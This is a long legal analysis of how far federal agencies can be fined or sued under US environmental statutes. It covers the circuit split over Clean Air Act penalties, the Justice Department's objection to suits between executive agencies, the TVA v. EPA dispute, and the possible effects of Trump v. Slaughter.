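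Meanwhile, the Department had 180 days to give EPA and the states an inventory of its mixed waste and the available treatment capacity. It then had to write a plan for each site that no existing permit, agreement or order covered. The plan needed a schedule for obtaining permits, building the equipment and working through the backlog where a treatment existed, or for developing a treatment where none did. A state with the necessary legal authority, or EPA in other states, had six months to approve, change or reject the plan. The regulator that approved a plan then had to issue an order enforcing it.

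Since 1995, other agencies have faced fines for storing mixed waste illegally. The Energy Department remains protected from these fines as long as it complies with its approved plan and the order enforcing it. If a plan requires a treatment unit to start running by June and the Department misses the date, the state can fine it for breaking the plan. Under the Act's wording, the Department also loses its protection against fines for the illegal storage.

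This was a reasonable way to handle a duty that nobody could perform immediately. States gained control over the schedule and a penalty for missing it, which gave them more power than an unenforceable storage limit had. But Congress set no end date for the Department's protection, so the arrangement's effect depends on how demanding the approved schedules are.

### Drinking water and underground tanks

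The 1992 Act amended only RCRA. *Yes, We Do Need a Clarification of the CERCLA Sovereign Immunity Waiver* (Peters, 1999) reports that in 1990 a task force from the offices of state governors and attorneys general had asked Congress to waive immunity clearly in the "applicable federal laws" generally. Congress has since extended the waiver one program at a time.

Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act next, in August 1996. The Act's old federal-facilities section used the same "process and sanctions" wording as the Clean Water Act, so after the Fernald decision it was unclear whether anyone could fine an agency for a past violation. EPA had been negotiating agreements and orders without penalties. Hooks (1997) explained to EPA's staff in *Draft Guidance on EPA's New Penalty Order Authority Against Federal Facilities* that the new section copies the 1992 Act almost word for word. The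 new section covers public water systems, underground injection of fluids, and state programs to protect the land around wells. States must spend the fines on the environment, as they must under the waste law.

Congress also authorized EPA to fine federal water suppliers up to $25,000 a day for each violation (the 1997 figure), with no limit on the total. At the time, EPA could fine a private supplier only $25,000 in total through its own procedure and had to go to court for more. A federal agency could therefore face a larger administrative fine than a company, but that fine was about as large as a court could have imposed on the company.

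If the agency has not paid within 18 months of a final order, any person can give 60 days' notice and then sue to make it pay. According to Hooks, the congressional debate records also show that Congress wanted agencies to pay these fines from their own appropriations, not from the general government fund for court judgments. This partly answers the doubt about whether a fine hurts the agency that broke the law.

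RCRA also regulates underground storage tanks, which mostly hold fuel, but they have their own federal-facilities section, which the 1992 Act did not amend. Congress added a similar waiver to that section in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and EPA now takes the view that it has full enforcement powers over federal agencies under the tank program. Citizens are in a weaker position than regulators to seek penalties for tank violations, because RCRA's citizen-suit section refers only to the penalties for hazardous waste violations.

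### The Clean Water Act and Superfund

Congress has not extended the waiver to the Clean Water Act. In 2011 it amended the Act's federal-facilities section to make agencies pay local stormwater fees, but it kept the penalty wording that Souter had read as not allowing punitive fines. States and citizens therefore still cannot obtain such fines against federal agencies. EPA has even less power, because it generally cannot issue orders to federal agencies under the Act either. The same limits apply to EPA under the laws on toxic substances, pesticides and emergency planning.

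Immunity can block more than fines. The Department of Justice's *Waiver of Sovereign Immunity With Respect to Whistleblower Provisions of Environmental Statutes* (2005) concluded that Congress had waived immunity from whistleblower claims by federal employees under the solid waste and clean air laws, but not under the Clean Water Act.

Superfund's waiver is short. Peters, a lawyer for the State of Colorado, counted about 165 words in its two main passages and estimated that the 1992 Act's waiver was three or four times as long. She argued that the clear-statement rule forces Congress to write at such length. Even so, the government was still denying that the 1992 text showed a clear intent to treat agencies like private parties.

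According to Peters, the Justice Department's position in 1999 was that agencies did not owe civil penalties under Superfund, and at least one federal appeals court had agreed. Courts have also held that Superfund's waiver of immunity excludes sites an agency has left, because it refers in the present tense to sites the agency owns or operates. Thousands of former military sites therefore fall outside the waiver. Ohio found schools and training facilities on 12 of these sites.

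In 1998 a Senate committee approved an amendment, sponsored by the Republican Wayne Allard and the Democrat Ron Wyden, that would have brought the Superfund waiver closer to the one in RCRA, but it did not become law. The Defense and Energy Departments opposed it, arguing that the existing waiver worked well and that new wording could let dissatisfied parties impose extra requirements on cleanups and delay them. Peters replied that a waiver removes a defense but does not change the underlying duties. She was arguing for her own side, but she seems right on this point, because the amendment would have held agencies to environmental laws only to the same extent as everyone else.

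### The appeals courts' split over air pollution

The Clean Air Act is harder to classify. Like the Clean Water Act, it has a federal-facilities section that subjects agencies to "process and sanctions", but it lacks the sentence that limits the government's liability for civil penalties. It also includes section 7604(e), added in 1977, which has no counterpart in the Clean Water Act. Under that section, nothing in "any other law of the United States" may restrict a state from "obtaining any judicial remedy or sanction" in state court, or "any administrative remedy or sanction" from a state agency, against the United States for breaking state air pollution law. The section ends by referring to the federal-facilities section for the rules on agencies' compliance.

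The first appeals ruling was the Sixth Circuit's *United States of America v. Tennessee Air Pollution Control Board* (1999). The Army had removed asbestos-covered pipe at an ammunition plant in Milan, Tennessee, without giving notice or following the state's handling rules, and a state board fined it $2,500. The federal government admitted the violations but went to court to have the fine set aside, relying on the Fernald decision. The Sixth Circuit ruled against the government.

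The judges based their ruling on section 7604(e), reading "any other law" to include sovereign immunity law and "any administrative remedy or sanction" to include an ordinary fine. They added that state agencies can seldom punish people for defying an order, since that power usually belongs to courts, so if the passage covered only coercive sanctions, its half about administrative agencies would mean almost nothing. They treated the closing reference to the federal-facilities section as a reminder of where to find an agency's duties.

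Four years later, the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *City of Jacksonville v. Department of the Navy* (2003). The city had accused the Navy of more than 250 violations between 1996 and 2001, involving sulfur limits, solvents, testing and record-keeping. At up to $10,000 each, the fines could have exceeded $2.5 million. The city did not allege that any of the violations were continuing, so it had no need for an injunction.

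The court began with the federal-facilities section and followed Souter's reasoning closely. Because "sanctions" again appears only beside "process", the court read it to mean coercive sanctions. Jacksonville pointed out that the Clean Air Act lacks the water law's limiting sentence, but the court replied that a missing sentence cannot be a clear waiver. It accepted that section 7604(e) waives some immunity rather than merely preserving existing remedies, because before 1977 states had no remedy in their own courts to preserve. But it thought "remedy or sanction" could mean either coercive or punitive fines. Since section 7604(e) refers to the federal-facilities section, the court gave it the same narrow scope.

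They also noted that Congress rewrote RCRA after the Fernald decision but left the air and water laws alone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Supreme Court did not interpret the Clean Air Act in that 1992 decision, and section 7604(e) already gave Congress some reason to think that states could collect air pollution fines.

A third appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, joined the Sixth in July 2021, in a decision reprinted in FindLaw's *State of North Carolina v. United States of America*. In 2016 a coal-fired boiler at the Marine Corps air station at Cherry Point failed a test for hazardous air pollutants. North Carolina fined the station $8,000, plus $472 in investigation costs, and the Marines refused to pay. Two of the three judges sided with the state. They noted that section 7604(e) does not contain the word "process", on which Souter had relied. It pairs "sanction" with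 "remedy", and the Supreme Court had earlier described a civil penalty as a type of remedy.

The third judge, G. Steven Agee, dissented on the fine. In his view, section 7604(e) governs where and how a state can proceed against an agency, while the federal-facilities section governs what the agency is liable for. He noted that the Clean Water Act also has "any" before "process and sanction", and Ohio had still lost. The majority had quoted a 1977 House report that said federal sites should face the same penalties as private ones, but Agee replied that under *Lane v. Peña* such a report cannot make up for unclear text.

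All these judges agreed that section 7604(e) waives some immunity and disagreed only about how much. The government has an advantage, because under *Cooper* its reading only has to be plausible for it to win. Its reading is weakest on the half of the passage about administrative agencies, because it is hard to say what an administrative sanction against a federal agency would usually be, if not a fine for past conduct. The Eleventh Circuit called the Sixth Circuit's argument about that half "merely inferential" but did not have to decide the question, because Jacksonville had sued in court.

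The definition of "person" also favors the states. The Clean Air Act's definition includes every agency, department and instrumentality of the United States. The Fourth Circuit's majority pointed out that the same amendments that created section 7604(e) also let EPA recover up to $25,000 a day from any "person." Congress evidently did not object in principle to punitive fines on federal air polluters. The Clean Water Act's definition leaves out federal agencies, a difference that matters more since *Kirtz*.

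The Supreme Court has not resolved the split. Allen's *How Clearly Does Congress Need to Waive Sovereign Immunity?* (2022) reviewed the records of eight sitting Justices and predicted that six would find no waiver and two would find one. Allen was a law student at the time and wrote before all nine Justices ruled against the government in *Kirtz*. Sisk's *The Continuing Drift of Federal Sovereign Immunity Jurisprudence* is more encouraging for the states because it argues that the Court has become less rigid about waivers as they have become more common. The states have stronger statutory text than Ohio had in 1992, but *Cooper* makes it risky to assume that they would win.

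Washington, Alabama, Tennessee and California have recovered punitive fines from federal sites under their air pollution laws, according to a footnote in the North Carolina decision. In 1993, the head of the General Accounting Office, who advises agencies on how they may spend their money, also took the view that an agency could have to pay such a fine.

Private citizens have less to rely on, because section 7604(e) protects only the rights of state, local and interstate authorities. The Sierra Club sued the Tennessee Valley Authority over smoke from a coal plant in Alabama and asked for $27,500 for each day of violation. The Eleventh Circuit refused the fines in 2005. The Clean Air Act's citizen-suit section names the United States as a possible defendant in one sentence and lets courts apply "any appropriate civil penalties" in the next. The court held that the first sentence does not subject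 the United States to the penalties in the second, and that punitive fines on an agency are not "appropriate" without a clear waiver. It could not use Souter's argument about the water law, because the air law's citizen-suit section does not depend on a penalty section that leaves out the United States.

### Who can obtain a fine

The table shows who can obtain a punitive fine from a federal agency under each statute. The entries for EPA depend partly on Justice Department opinions about EPA's power to fine other agencies, and the Superfund entries reflect the Department's position in 1999.

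| Statute | State | EPA | Private citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCRA, hazardous waste | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the citizen-suit conditions are met |
| RCRA, underground tanks | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Yes | Yes | Only by suing to collect an unpaid EPA fine |
| Clean Air Act | Yes in the Fourth and Sixth Circuits, no in the Eleventh, unsettled elsewhere | Yes | No in the Eleventh Circuit, unsettled elsewhere |
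| Clean Water Act | No | No | No |
| Superfund | No | Only if a cleanup agreement provides for one | No |

The Fourth and Sixth Circuits cover nine states between them, from Michigan to South Carolina. The Eleventh covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

Suppose an Army base has leaked hazardous solvent from storage drums into the soil, discharged more metal into a river than its water permit allows, and run a boiler without an air permit. Each violation lasted 100 days and ended before anyone took action. If state law set the fine for each at $10,000 a day, a private company would owe the state $3 million.

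The base owes $2 million if it is in Tennessee, for the solvent and the boiler, but $1 million if it is in Florida, for the solvent alone. In a state outside the three circuits, the fine for the boiler would depend on how a court there read section 7604(e). The base owes nothing for the river in any state. An injunction would not help the state because the violations have already stopped.

Florida could also ask EPA to fine the base for the boiler, since EPA's power to do so does not depend on section 7604(e). EPA could not fine the base over the river. *Federal Facilities Compliance* (Brown 2008), by a Jacksonville enforcement official, lists the options left to cities after the Navy's victory as referring cases to EPA, taking the issue to the Supreme Court, asking Congress to amend the Act, or no longer imposing the fines.

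The fine can depend on how the solvent escaped. RCRA does not cover industrial discharges from a pipe that needs a Clean Water Act permit. The base owes $1 million because its drums leaked into the ground. It would have owed no fine if it had piped the same solvent into the river for 100 days and then stopped.

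## The argument that EPA cannot sue another executive agency

If the Florida base refused to pay an EPA fine for its boiler, EPA could not take the Army to court, because the Justice Department has taken the view since the 1970s that the Constitution does not let one executive agency sue another. No statute forbids such a suit. The Department's view is hard to test in court because EPA relies on the Department to file its lawsuits, and the Department will not file one it considers unconstitutional.

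Congress can waive sovereign immunity, but if the Department is right, no statute can authorize these suits, because the Constitution rules them out.

### The two constitutional arguments

Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the President, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court said that the President may supervise and guide other officials in interpreting the statutes they administer. The "unitary executive theory" is the broader view that the President controls everything the executive branch does. If EPA believes that an Energy Department plant needs a hazardous waste permit and the Energy Department disagrees, the President can dismiss the heads of both agencies. On this theory, the President should therefore settle the dispute, and a judge who settled it would be doing the President's job.

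Article III limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". A dispute is "justiciable", or fit for a court to decide, only if the parties have a real conflict of interest. People cannot sue themselves, partly because someone who controls both sides could arrange the result and then use it against an outsider. The Department of Justice's *EPA v. TVA*, a 2004 petition to the Supreme Court, cites two mining companies that were fighting a lawsuit in 1892 when the same people gained control of both, and the Court refused to continue the case. The Justice Department sees EPA and the Energy Department as similarly under common control. It adds that a ruling between them would only be advice, because the President could tell the winner to do what the loser wanted.

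Each argument covers a situation that the other misses. If the President can order EPA to drop its suit, the suit continues only because the President allows it, and it is hard to see what authority the judge has taken from the President. But that control also makes the dispute look unreal under Article III. If Congress barred the President from stopping the suit, EPA and the Energy Department would be real opponents, but the President would lose the power to supervise them. Congress would therefore struggle to design a suit that avoids both objections, although this does not prove that either objection is right.

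### How the Justice Department reached its position

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, stated this position in 1977, when it concluded that no court could hear a dispute over the Internal Revenue Service's attempt to tax the Postal Service. The objection to lawsuits between agencies therefore predates the Reagan administration, even if the broader unitary executive theory does not. *The Manacled Octopus* (Tucker, 2005) quotes a critic who called that theory a "myth" that the Reagan administration had concocted.

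In August 1983, lawyers in one of EPA's regional offices reached the opposite conclusion, writing that EPA could sue the Energy Department in federal court if the department broke the waste law, RCRA. They said they had found no case in which a court had refused to hear a dispute within the executive branch for lack of a real controversy. The chairman of a House oversight subcommittee asked the Justice Department whether they were right.

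The Justice Department answered in a letter of December 4, 1985, which OLC drafted and another department official signed. In the Department of Justice's *Ability of the Environmental Protection Agency to Sue Another Government Agency* (1985), OLC cited two cases that the regional lawyers had missed. In 1945 an appeals court rejected a government-owned corporation's claim against the United States over damaged cargo. In 1962 a trial court refused to let the Tennessee Valley Authority take land from another agency by eminent domain. OLC agreed that RCRA and the Superfund law bind federal agencies, but wrote that the executive branch must secure their compliance internally, not in court.

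OLC also relied on two rulings from 1985 in which companies facing Superfund suits had tried to add federal agencies as defendants. Both courts refused because the United States was already the plaintiff. These rulings support OLC's position less than it suggested, because neither judge had to decide whether EPA could sue an agency, and one explained that the companies should have brought a counterclaim against the United States instead.

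F. Henry Habicht, who ran the Justice Department's land and natural resources division, took the same position before Congress in 1987, testifying that "Executive Branch agencies may not sue one another". He also said that one agency could not order another to comply unless the other agency first had a chance to contest the order within the executive branch.

The Air Force soon used Habicht's testimony to claim a wider immunity. In 1986 radioactive material had spilled from a barrel at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear materials, proposed a fine of $102,500 because it believed Air Force staff had not reported the spill properly. The Air Force replied that the NRC could not issue a final order until the President had reviewed the dispute, and that nobody could collect the fine in court.

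OLC rejected the first claim in the Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1989). It reasoned that the President must have the opportunity to review such a dispute but need not review it, and that the Air Force had known about the proposed fine for almost a year without raising it with the President. OLC was more sympathetic to the claim about collection. It thought a lawsuit between the two agencies would raise "substantial constitutional problems", but it did not have to resolve them because the Atomic Energy Act lets the Attorney General decide whether to sue over an unpaid fine. The Attorney General could decline to sue and instead decide within the executive branch whether the Air Force owed the money.

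At the time, the President could dismiss an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so the President did not fully control the NRC. OLC applied its position anyway, pointing out that the Postal Service had also been partly independent in 1977, and that in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Supreme Court had treated officials with this kind of job protection as members of the executive branch.

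OLC's 1994 opinion concerned housing discrimination. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) believed it could bring charges against the Department of Agriculture under the Fair Housing Act. Either side could then have moved the case from HUD's administrative judge to a federal court. There, the Attorney General would have had to sue on behalf of the complainant while also representing the Department of Agriculture. HUD argued that the complainant's grievance made the case more than a dispute between agencies. OLC replied that the Attorney General would be representing the government's interests as well as the complainant's.

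In the Department of Justice's *Authority of Department of Housing and Urban Development to Initiate Enforcement Actions* (1994), OLC decided the matter with a clear-statement rule, under which a statute should not be read to let one executive agency prosecute another unless Congress has expressly said so. The Fair Housing Act defined the possible targets of a charge broadly but did not mention federal agencies. The rule resembles the one that defeated Ohio in the Fernald case, but it protects the President's authority rather than public money.

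OLC also refused to keep HUD's internal procedure without the lawsuits. Removing the courts would have solved the Article III problem, but Congress would still have been dictating how the President's subordinates settled their disputes, which OLC thought was the President's choice. OLC also thought that keeping half of the enforcement scheme would amount to rewriting the Act.

The 1985 letter stated that a court could not hear a suit by EPA against the Energy Department. In 1989 and 1994, OLC was less firm, finding such suits constitutionally doubtful but deciding on narrower grounds. Under the clear-statement rule, Congress could also permit enforcement outside court, and in 1997 and 2000 OLC found that two statutes were clear enough to let EPA fine agencies through its own procedure.

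### When courts have heard the government argue with itself

The oldest attempt at a lawsuit within the executive branch came in 1793, when the Attorney General sued the Secretary of War over pensions for disabled veterans. That year Congress had expressly authorized such a suit. The two officials had agreed on it in advance and nobody opposed it, but the Attorney General gave up after some Justices questioned whether it could proceed. Mead's *Interagency Litigation and Article III* (2013) finds this history suggestive but not conclusive, because the Court never explained its doubts. Mead was a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity.

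*United States v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1949) seems at first to contradict the Justice Department's argument, because the United States was both plaintiff and defendant. During the Second World War, railroads charged the government their full freight rate even though the government had done some of the handling at the port itself. The government complained to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroad charges, and lost. It then sued to overturn the decision. A statute made the United States the defendant in such cases, and the same Justice Department official signed both the complaint and the answer.

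A lower court dismissed the case, reasoning that nobody can sue himself. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that judges must look behind the names of the parties. It found that the real dispute was between the government and the railroads, which wanted to keep the money and had joined the case to defend the Commission's decision.

This reasoning helps the Justice Department more than the result does. The Court accepted the rule against suing oneself and allowed the case because private companies stood to gain or lose. If EPA sued the Energy Department over a permit, no private company would stand to gain or lose. But EPA can also use the John Smith example, because the Court told judges to examine whose interests are at stake, not just whether both parties belong to the government.

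*United States v. Nixon* (1974) is harder for the Department to explain. A special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal had demanded records from President Richard Nixon for a criminal trial. Nixon argued that a court could not settle a disagreement within the executive branch. The Supreme Court heard the case anyway. Its reasons included the prosecutor's independence under a Justice Department regulation, the two sides' determined opposition, and the fact that courts routinely decide what evidence a criminal trial may use.

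OLC explained the case in 1985 by arguing that Nixon had a personal interest in the records and could not be trusted to settle the dispute impartially. A President has no such stake in an ordinary disagreement over pollution. That distinction is sensible, but OLC went too far in 1989 when it described Nixon as, in effect, a private party. As Mead points out, Nixon was claiming executive privilege, which belongs to the presidency, not to a private person. The Supreme Court stressed that the setting was unique, so *Nixon* shows that the bar has at least one exception, but not that EPA falls within it.

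Less dramatic cases are also hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's position. The Federal Labor Relations Authority, which oversees labor relations in the federal workforce, regularly faces other agencies in court because a statute lets them appeal its decisions. Courts have usually heard these appeals without discussing whether they had the power to do so. The Justice Department has itself sued other agencies. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed it to challenge the Federal Maritime Commission's decision to exempt some shipping companies from antitrust law. The court thought it was enough that the Department was defending its view of antitrust policy.

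In 1995, however, the Supreme Court held that the relevant statute did not allow a Labor Department official to challenge a benefits decision by a board in the same department. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it would be "most inappropriate" for courts to regularly settle policy disputes within the executive branch. The decision rested on a statute, not on Article III, but it makes the 1982 ruling a weak precedent.

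### Where three scholars would draw the line

Michael Steinberg's article *Can EPA Sue Other Federal Agencies?* (1990) and several courts have drawn a two-part test from *Nixon*. A judge asks whether courts traditionally decide the kind of issue involved, and then whether the two agencies are truly opposed. EPA could probably pass this test, because courts routinely decide whether a plant needs a permit, and an agency that has refused for years to get one is plainly opposed to EPA.

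Mead objects that almost any dispute would pass a test based on *Nixon*. Any legal question can be called traditional, and two agencies that have hired lawyers and filed briefs will look opposed. The Supreme Court never described the features of *Nixon* as a test, and it has since become stricter about who may sue. A plaintiff must now show a specific kind of injury, not just a strong disagreement.

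In his 1991 article *United States v. United States*, Herz was less worried about this. In Mead's account, Herz thought it "absurdly formalistic" to treat the whole federal government as one person, given how varied its interests are. In this view, the fact that two agencies have ended up in court is enough to show the disagreement Article III requires. Herz's reservations about some suits over policy concerned the President's authority, not the limits on judges.

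Mead proposes a narrower rule. The United States has "sovereign" interests, such as enforcing its laws and deciding what the public good requires. Like a company, an agency also has "proprietary" interests in its property, money and staff. Two agencies cannot sue each other when both claim to speak for the United States as sovereign, because they are asserting the same interest. They can sue each other if at least one is acting as an employer, a customer or a regulated business. On this view, the railroad case was rightly decided, since the government was a customer, but the Justice Department should have lost its suit against the Federal Maritime Commission.

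Mead, a Justice Department lawyer, set out to defend limits on suits between agencies, but Mead's rule would allow the suit that OLC ruled out in 1985, at least under Article III. EPA acts as sovereign when it enforces RCRA, while the Energy Department acts much like any other operator when it runs a plant that needs a permit. Mead concedes in a footnote that the United States can take an agency to court in this situation. Mead did not try to resolve the separate objection under Article II.

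He also offers the best evidence that the fear of collusion is justified. In 1983 an EPA official told Congress that the Army wanted protection from lawsuits by states and citizens once it had reached a compliance agreement with EPA, even if the agreement let it miss statutory deadlines. EPA had planned to provide this "shield" by filing such agreements in court, but the Justice Department stopped it. Two agencies under one President would have used a friendly lawsuit to block outsiders with a real grievance. A judge could guard against this by refusing to approve weak settlements, so the danger does not justify banning every suit. But it is a better reason for caution than the claim that EPA and the Army never really disagree.

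The argument that a ruling would only be advice is weaker. Mead notes that the President can pardon anyone a federal court convicts, yet nobody thinks criminal trials are advisory. The argument also fits policy disagreements better than disputes over a legal duty. If a court held that RCRA required a permit, the President could not lawfully tell the Energy Department to operate without one unless a statutory exemption applied.

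### One Justice Department for both sides

Superfund cases show how the Department's position works when the government is both enforcer and polluter. Federal agencies often share responsibility for contamination at privately owned sites because they once owned the land or sent waste there. When EPA wants to recover the cost of a cleanup, the Justice Department sues the companies but not the agencies. The companies then bring claims against the United States to make the agencies pay their share, and the Justice Department defends the agencies in the same case in which it is suing the companies.

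Tucker, an EPA lawyer writing in a personal capacity, describes some of the results. A single Justice Department lawyer may question a witness both to support EPA's claim and build a defense for the agency that helped cause the pollution. Lawyers on the two sides have exchanged briefs and comments so that the government takes a single position. Federal agencies also tend to get better settlements. A company may have to carry out the cleanup by fixed dates and pay penalties if it is late, while an agency usually only has to contribute money and owes no penalty for paying late. Companies that notice the difference have less reason to settle quickly.

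According to Tucker, the conflict was starkest in the Supreme Court case *Cooper Industries v. Aviall Services* (2004). Aviall had bought contaminated property from Cooper, cleaned up the pollution and sued Cooper for part of the cost. Twenty-three states and many businesses supported Aviall, arguing that companies would stop cleaning up voluntarily if they could not recover money from other polluters. EPA had long taken the same position. But the Justice Department supported Cooper, and the Court agreed that the section Aviall had used applied only during or after certain enforcement suits. Tucker infers that the Department wanted to protect federal agencies from similar claims.

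That inference is plausible, since federal agencies had polluted many such sites and stood to save money. But the Department's lawyer gave the Court another explanation, which was that experts rather than judges would decide how to clean up a site if companies had to settle with the government first. Tucker also accepts that choosing between two policies in a case like *Aviall* is a proper job for the executive branch. His complaint is stronger when EPA is the plaintiff and another agency is liable, because EPA then has no lawyer of its own to press its claim.

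He proposes internal "firewalls", under which separate teams of Justice Department lawyers would represent EPA and the polluting agency without sharing information. Senior officials could still settle the dispute, so the President would keep control. Firewalls would give EPA a better advocate but would not let it start a case against another agency.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority's challenge

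The Justice Department's position came before a court when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that had refused to apply for Kentucky's permits in the 1970s, sued EPA. TVA owned 11 coal-fired power plants and changed some of their generating units between 1982 and 1996. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant needs a permit before it makes a change that increases its pollution, but EPA's rules exempt routine maintenance, repair and replacement. EPA decided that TVA's changes were not routine and, on November 3, 1999, ordered it to seek permits for work at nine facilities.

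If a private utility had defied this order, EPA could have sought an administrative fine or asked the Justice Department to sue. The Department would not sue TVA, so in May 2000 EPA offered to reconsider the order and told TVA to obey it in the meantime. Because the Act had no procedure for reconsidering such an order, EPA improvised one. An administrative law judge held a six-day hearing at which both sides questioned witnesses. In September EPA's Environmental Appeals Board issued a 188-page decision that upheld the order in part.

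Meanwhile, the Justice Department had told TVA in writing not to sue EPA. TVA sued anyway, and private companies including Alabama Power and Duke Energy also filed challenges. In January 2002 the Eleventh Circuit rejected the Department's request to dismiss TVA's case. It held that TVA could go to court without the Attorney General's permission, partly because TVA had represented itself since its founding in 1933, according to the Department of Justice.

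The court then applied the two-part test from *Nixon*. It found that the issue was one courts traditionally decide, because a private utility could have asked judges to review the same kind of order. Environmental Law Reporter's *Tennessee Valley Auth. v. EPA* notes that the court also found concrete adversity, even though the President could dismiss the leaders of both agencies. The court relied on the genuine disagreement between EPA and TVA and on what it called TVA's "unique independence". This makes the ruling less useful against an ordinary department such as the Army, which has no comparable history of running its own affairs.

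In June 2003, the court dismissed the case without deciding whether TVA needed the permits, although TVA seemed to have won the right to a decision and the court had heard argument on the question. It relied on a reason that none of the parties had raised. The Clean Air Act lets EPA issue a compliance order on the basis of "any information available", which the judges thought could include a newspaper clipping or an anonymous phone tip. Anyone who disobeyed the order could face heavy fines or prison. As the judges read the Act, a court would decide only whether EPA had some information, not whether the violation had happened.

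The Eleventh Circuit held that this scheme denied the constitutional right to a fair hearing, known as due process, and gave EPA a power that belongs to courts. EPA's voluntary six-day hearing did not cure these defects, because the Act itself did not require a hearing. The court therefore treated compliance orders as having no legal force. It called the order "legally inconsequential" and said that TVA was "free to ignore" it until EPA proved a violation in a federal trial court. Because the order had no legal effect, an appeals court had nothing to review.

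If TVA had been a private company, EPA could have followed the court's instructions and sued. But the Justice Department's position prevented EPA from suing TVA, so TVA could ignore EPA's order, which had no force without a lawsuit.

The government asked the Supreme Court to take the case in February 2004. It argued that the Eleventh Circuit had misread the Act, because EPA must actually find a violation before it issues an order, and a judge can examine that finding before imposing any penalty. It warned that EPA issued more than a thousand orders a year under various environmental statutes, and that polluters could ignore them if doing so carried no penalty. It also argued that TVA had no due process rights because it was part of the United States.

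In the petition, the lawyers also argued again that TVA and EPA had no real dispute that a court could decide, and that TVA needed the Attorney General's permission to sue. They acknowledged that rulings on the first point conflicted. Four trial courts had considered disputes between TVA and agencies under the President's control, and three had found that they could decide them.

In the petition, the Justice Department's lawyers conceded that if the department was right about Article III, EPA could never get a court to enforce its order against TVA. The order would then have no legal consequences, and even the private companies could not challenge it. The government was defending the force of EPA's orders against everyone else while arguing that an order against a federal agency had no force in court.

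The Supreme Court declined to hear *Leavitt v. Tennessee Valley Authority* on May 3, 2004. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, so the Court left open whether executive agencies can sue each other. The value of the Eleventh Circuit's 2002 ruling is also uncertain. Mead describes that opinion as withdrawn in 2003, although the government's petition still asked the Supreme Court to correct it. TVA never got a ruling on whether it needed the permits, and the Justice Department did not have to change its position.

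### What Trump v. Slaughter changes

In their 2004 petition, the government lawyers had to explain why the Supreme Court had decided other cases between federal agencies. They answered in part that many of those cases involved "independent" agencies, whose leaders the President could dismiss only for good cause. The President could not simply tell such an agency to give way, so its dispute with another agency was more real. The leaders' protection from dismissal depended on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

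On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without the cause that the statute required. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a six-justice majority that this limit on removal was unconstitutional. He reasoned that Article II gives all executive power to the President, so anyone who uses it must answer to him and be removable at will. The Court held that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases through its own procedure and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States.

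The Court ruled only on FTC commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) infers that the President can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court left open whether its ruling applies to some specialized courts and lower-ranking officials. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history.

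The effect of *Slaughter* on lawsuits between agencies must be inferred, because the case was not about such lawsuits. If the President can dismiss the members of the NRC at will, a dispute like the one over the Wright-Patterson spill looks the same as one between EPA and the Energy Department. The Justice Department can argue that almost no federal regulator is now independent enough to be a real opponent of another agency. It can also cite the Court's view that suing on behalf of the United States is an executive power under the President's control.

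Some suits between agencies remain possible after the decision. The Department's explanation of the railroad case still holds, because that case depended on the private companies' money and not on the Commission's independence. Mead's rule would also survive, since it does not depend on whether the President can dismiss an agency's leaders. A court that adopted it could still hear a regulator's claim against an agency acting as an employer or a polluter. But a judge who accepts the reasoning in *Slaughter* is more likely to sympathize with the Article II objection, which Mead left unanswered.

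*Slaughter* makes little direct difference to EPA, whose Administrator has always served at the President's pleasure. It has a larger effect on what Congress could create in EPA's place. According to the Department of Justice, members of Congress proposed a Special Environmental Counsel in the 1980s, independent of both the President and the Justice Department, and the administration drafted an objection to the bill. In 1988, President Reagan vetoed a similar plan to let a special counsel take agencies to court over the treatment of whistleblowers.

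Before 2026, supporters of an independent environmental enforcer could have relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. They might now point out that the Court was concerned with agencies that enforce the law against private parties, while this official would act only against the government. That argument has only a limited chance of success, because the official would still be suing in the name of the United States. If the President could dismiss the official for filing the case, the new office would have the same weakness as EPA.

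The Justice Department's objection to suits between agencies limits EPA to the orders and fines it can impose on other agencies without going to court. The objection does not stop a state or a private group from suing a federal polluter, although in 2026 the Department also claimed control over private suits.

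## Orders and penalties that EPA can impose within the executive branch

EPA can fine another federal agency, such as the Army, but cannot sue it over an unpaid fine. Under the laws on hazardous waste, drinking water and air pollution, EPA can bring a case against the agency before EPA's own judges, order it to correct a violation and set a penalty. The Justice Department accepts that this is constitutional as long as the President can intervene.

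### The 1997 opinion on air pollution fines

In 1990 Congress let EPA fine "any person" under the Clean Air Act without going to court. The maximum was then $25,000 a day after a formal hearing, or $5,000 a day for minor violations that an inspector could cite on the spot. In 1995 EPA asked the Justice Department to confirm that this power covered federal agencies, and the Defense Department objected.

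The Defense Department argued that EPA could fine federal agencies only if Congress had expressly granted it that power. The Act defines "person" to include every agency of the United States, but the Department thought this general definition was not enough. The Act also lets either side take a disputed fine to federal court, so judges could end up settling a dispute within the executive branch.

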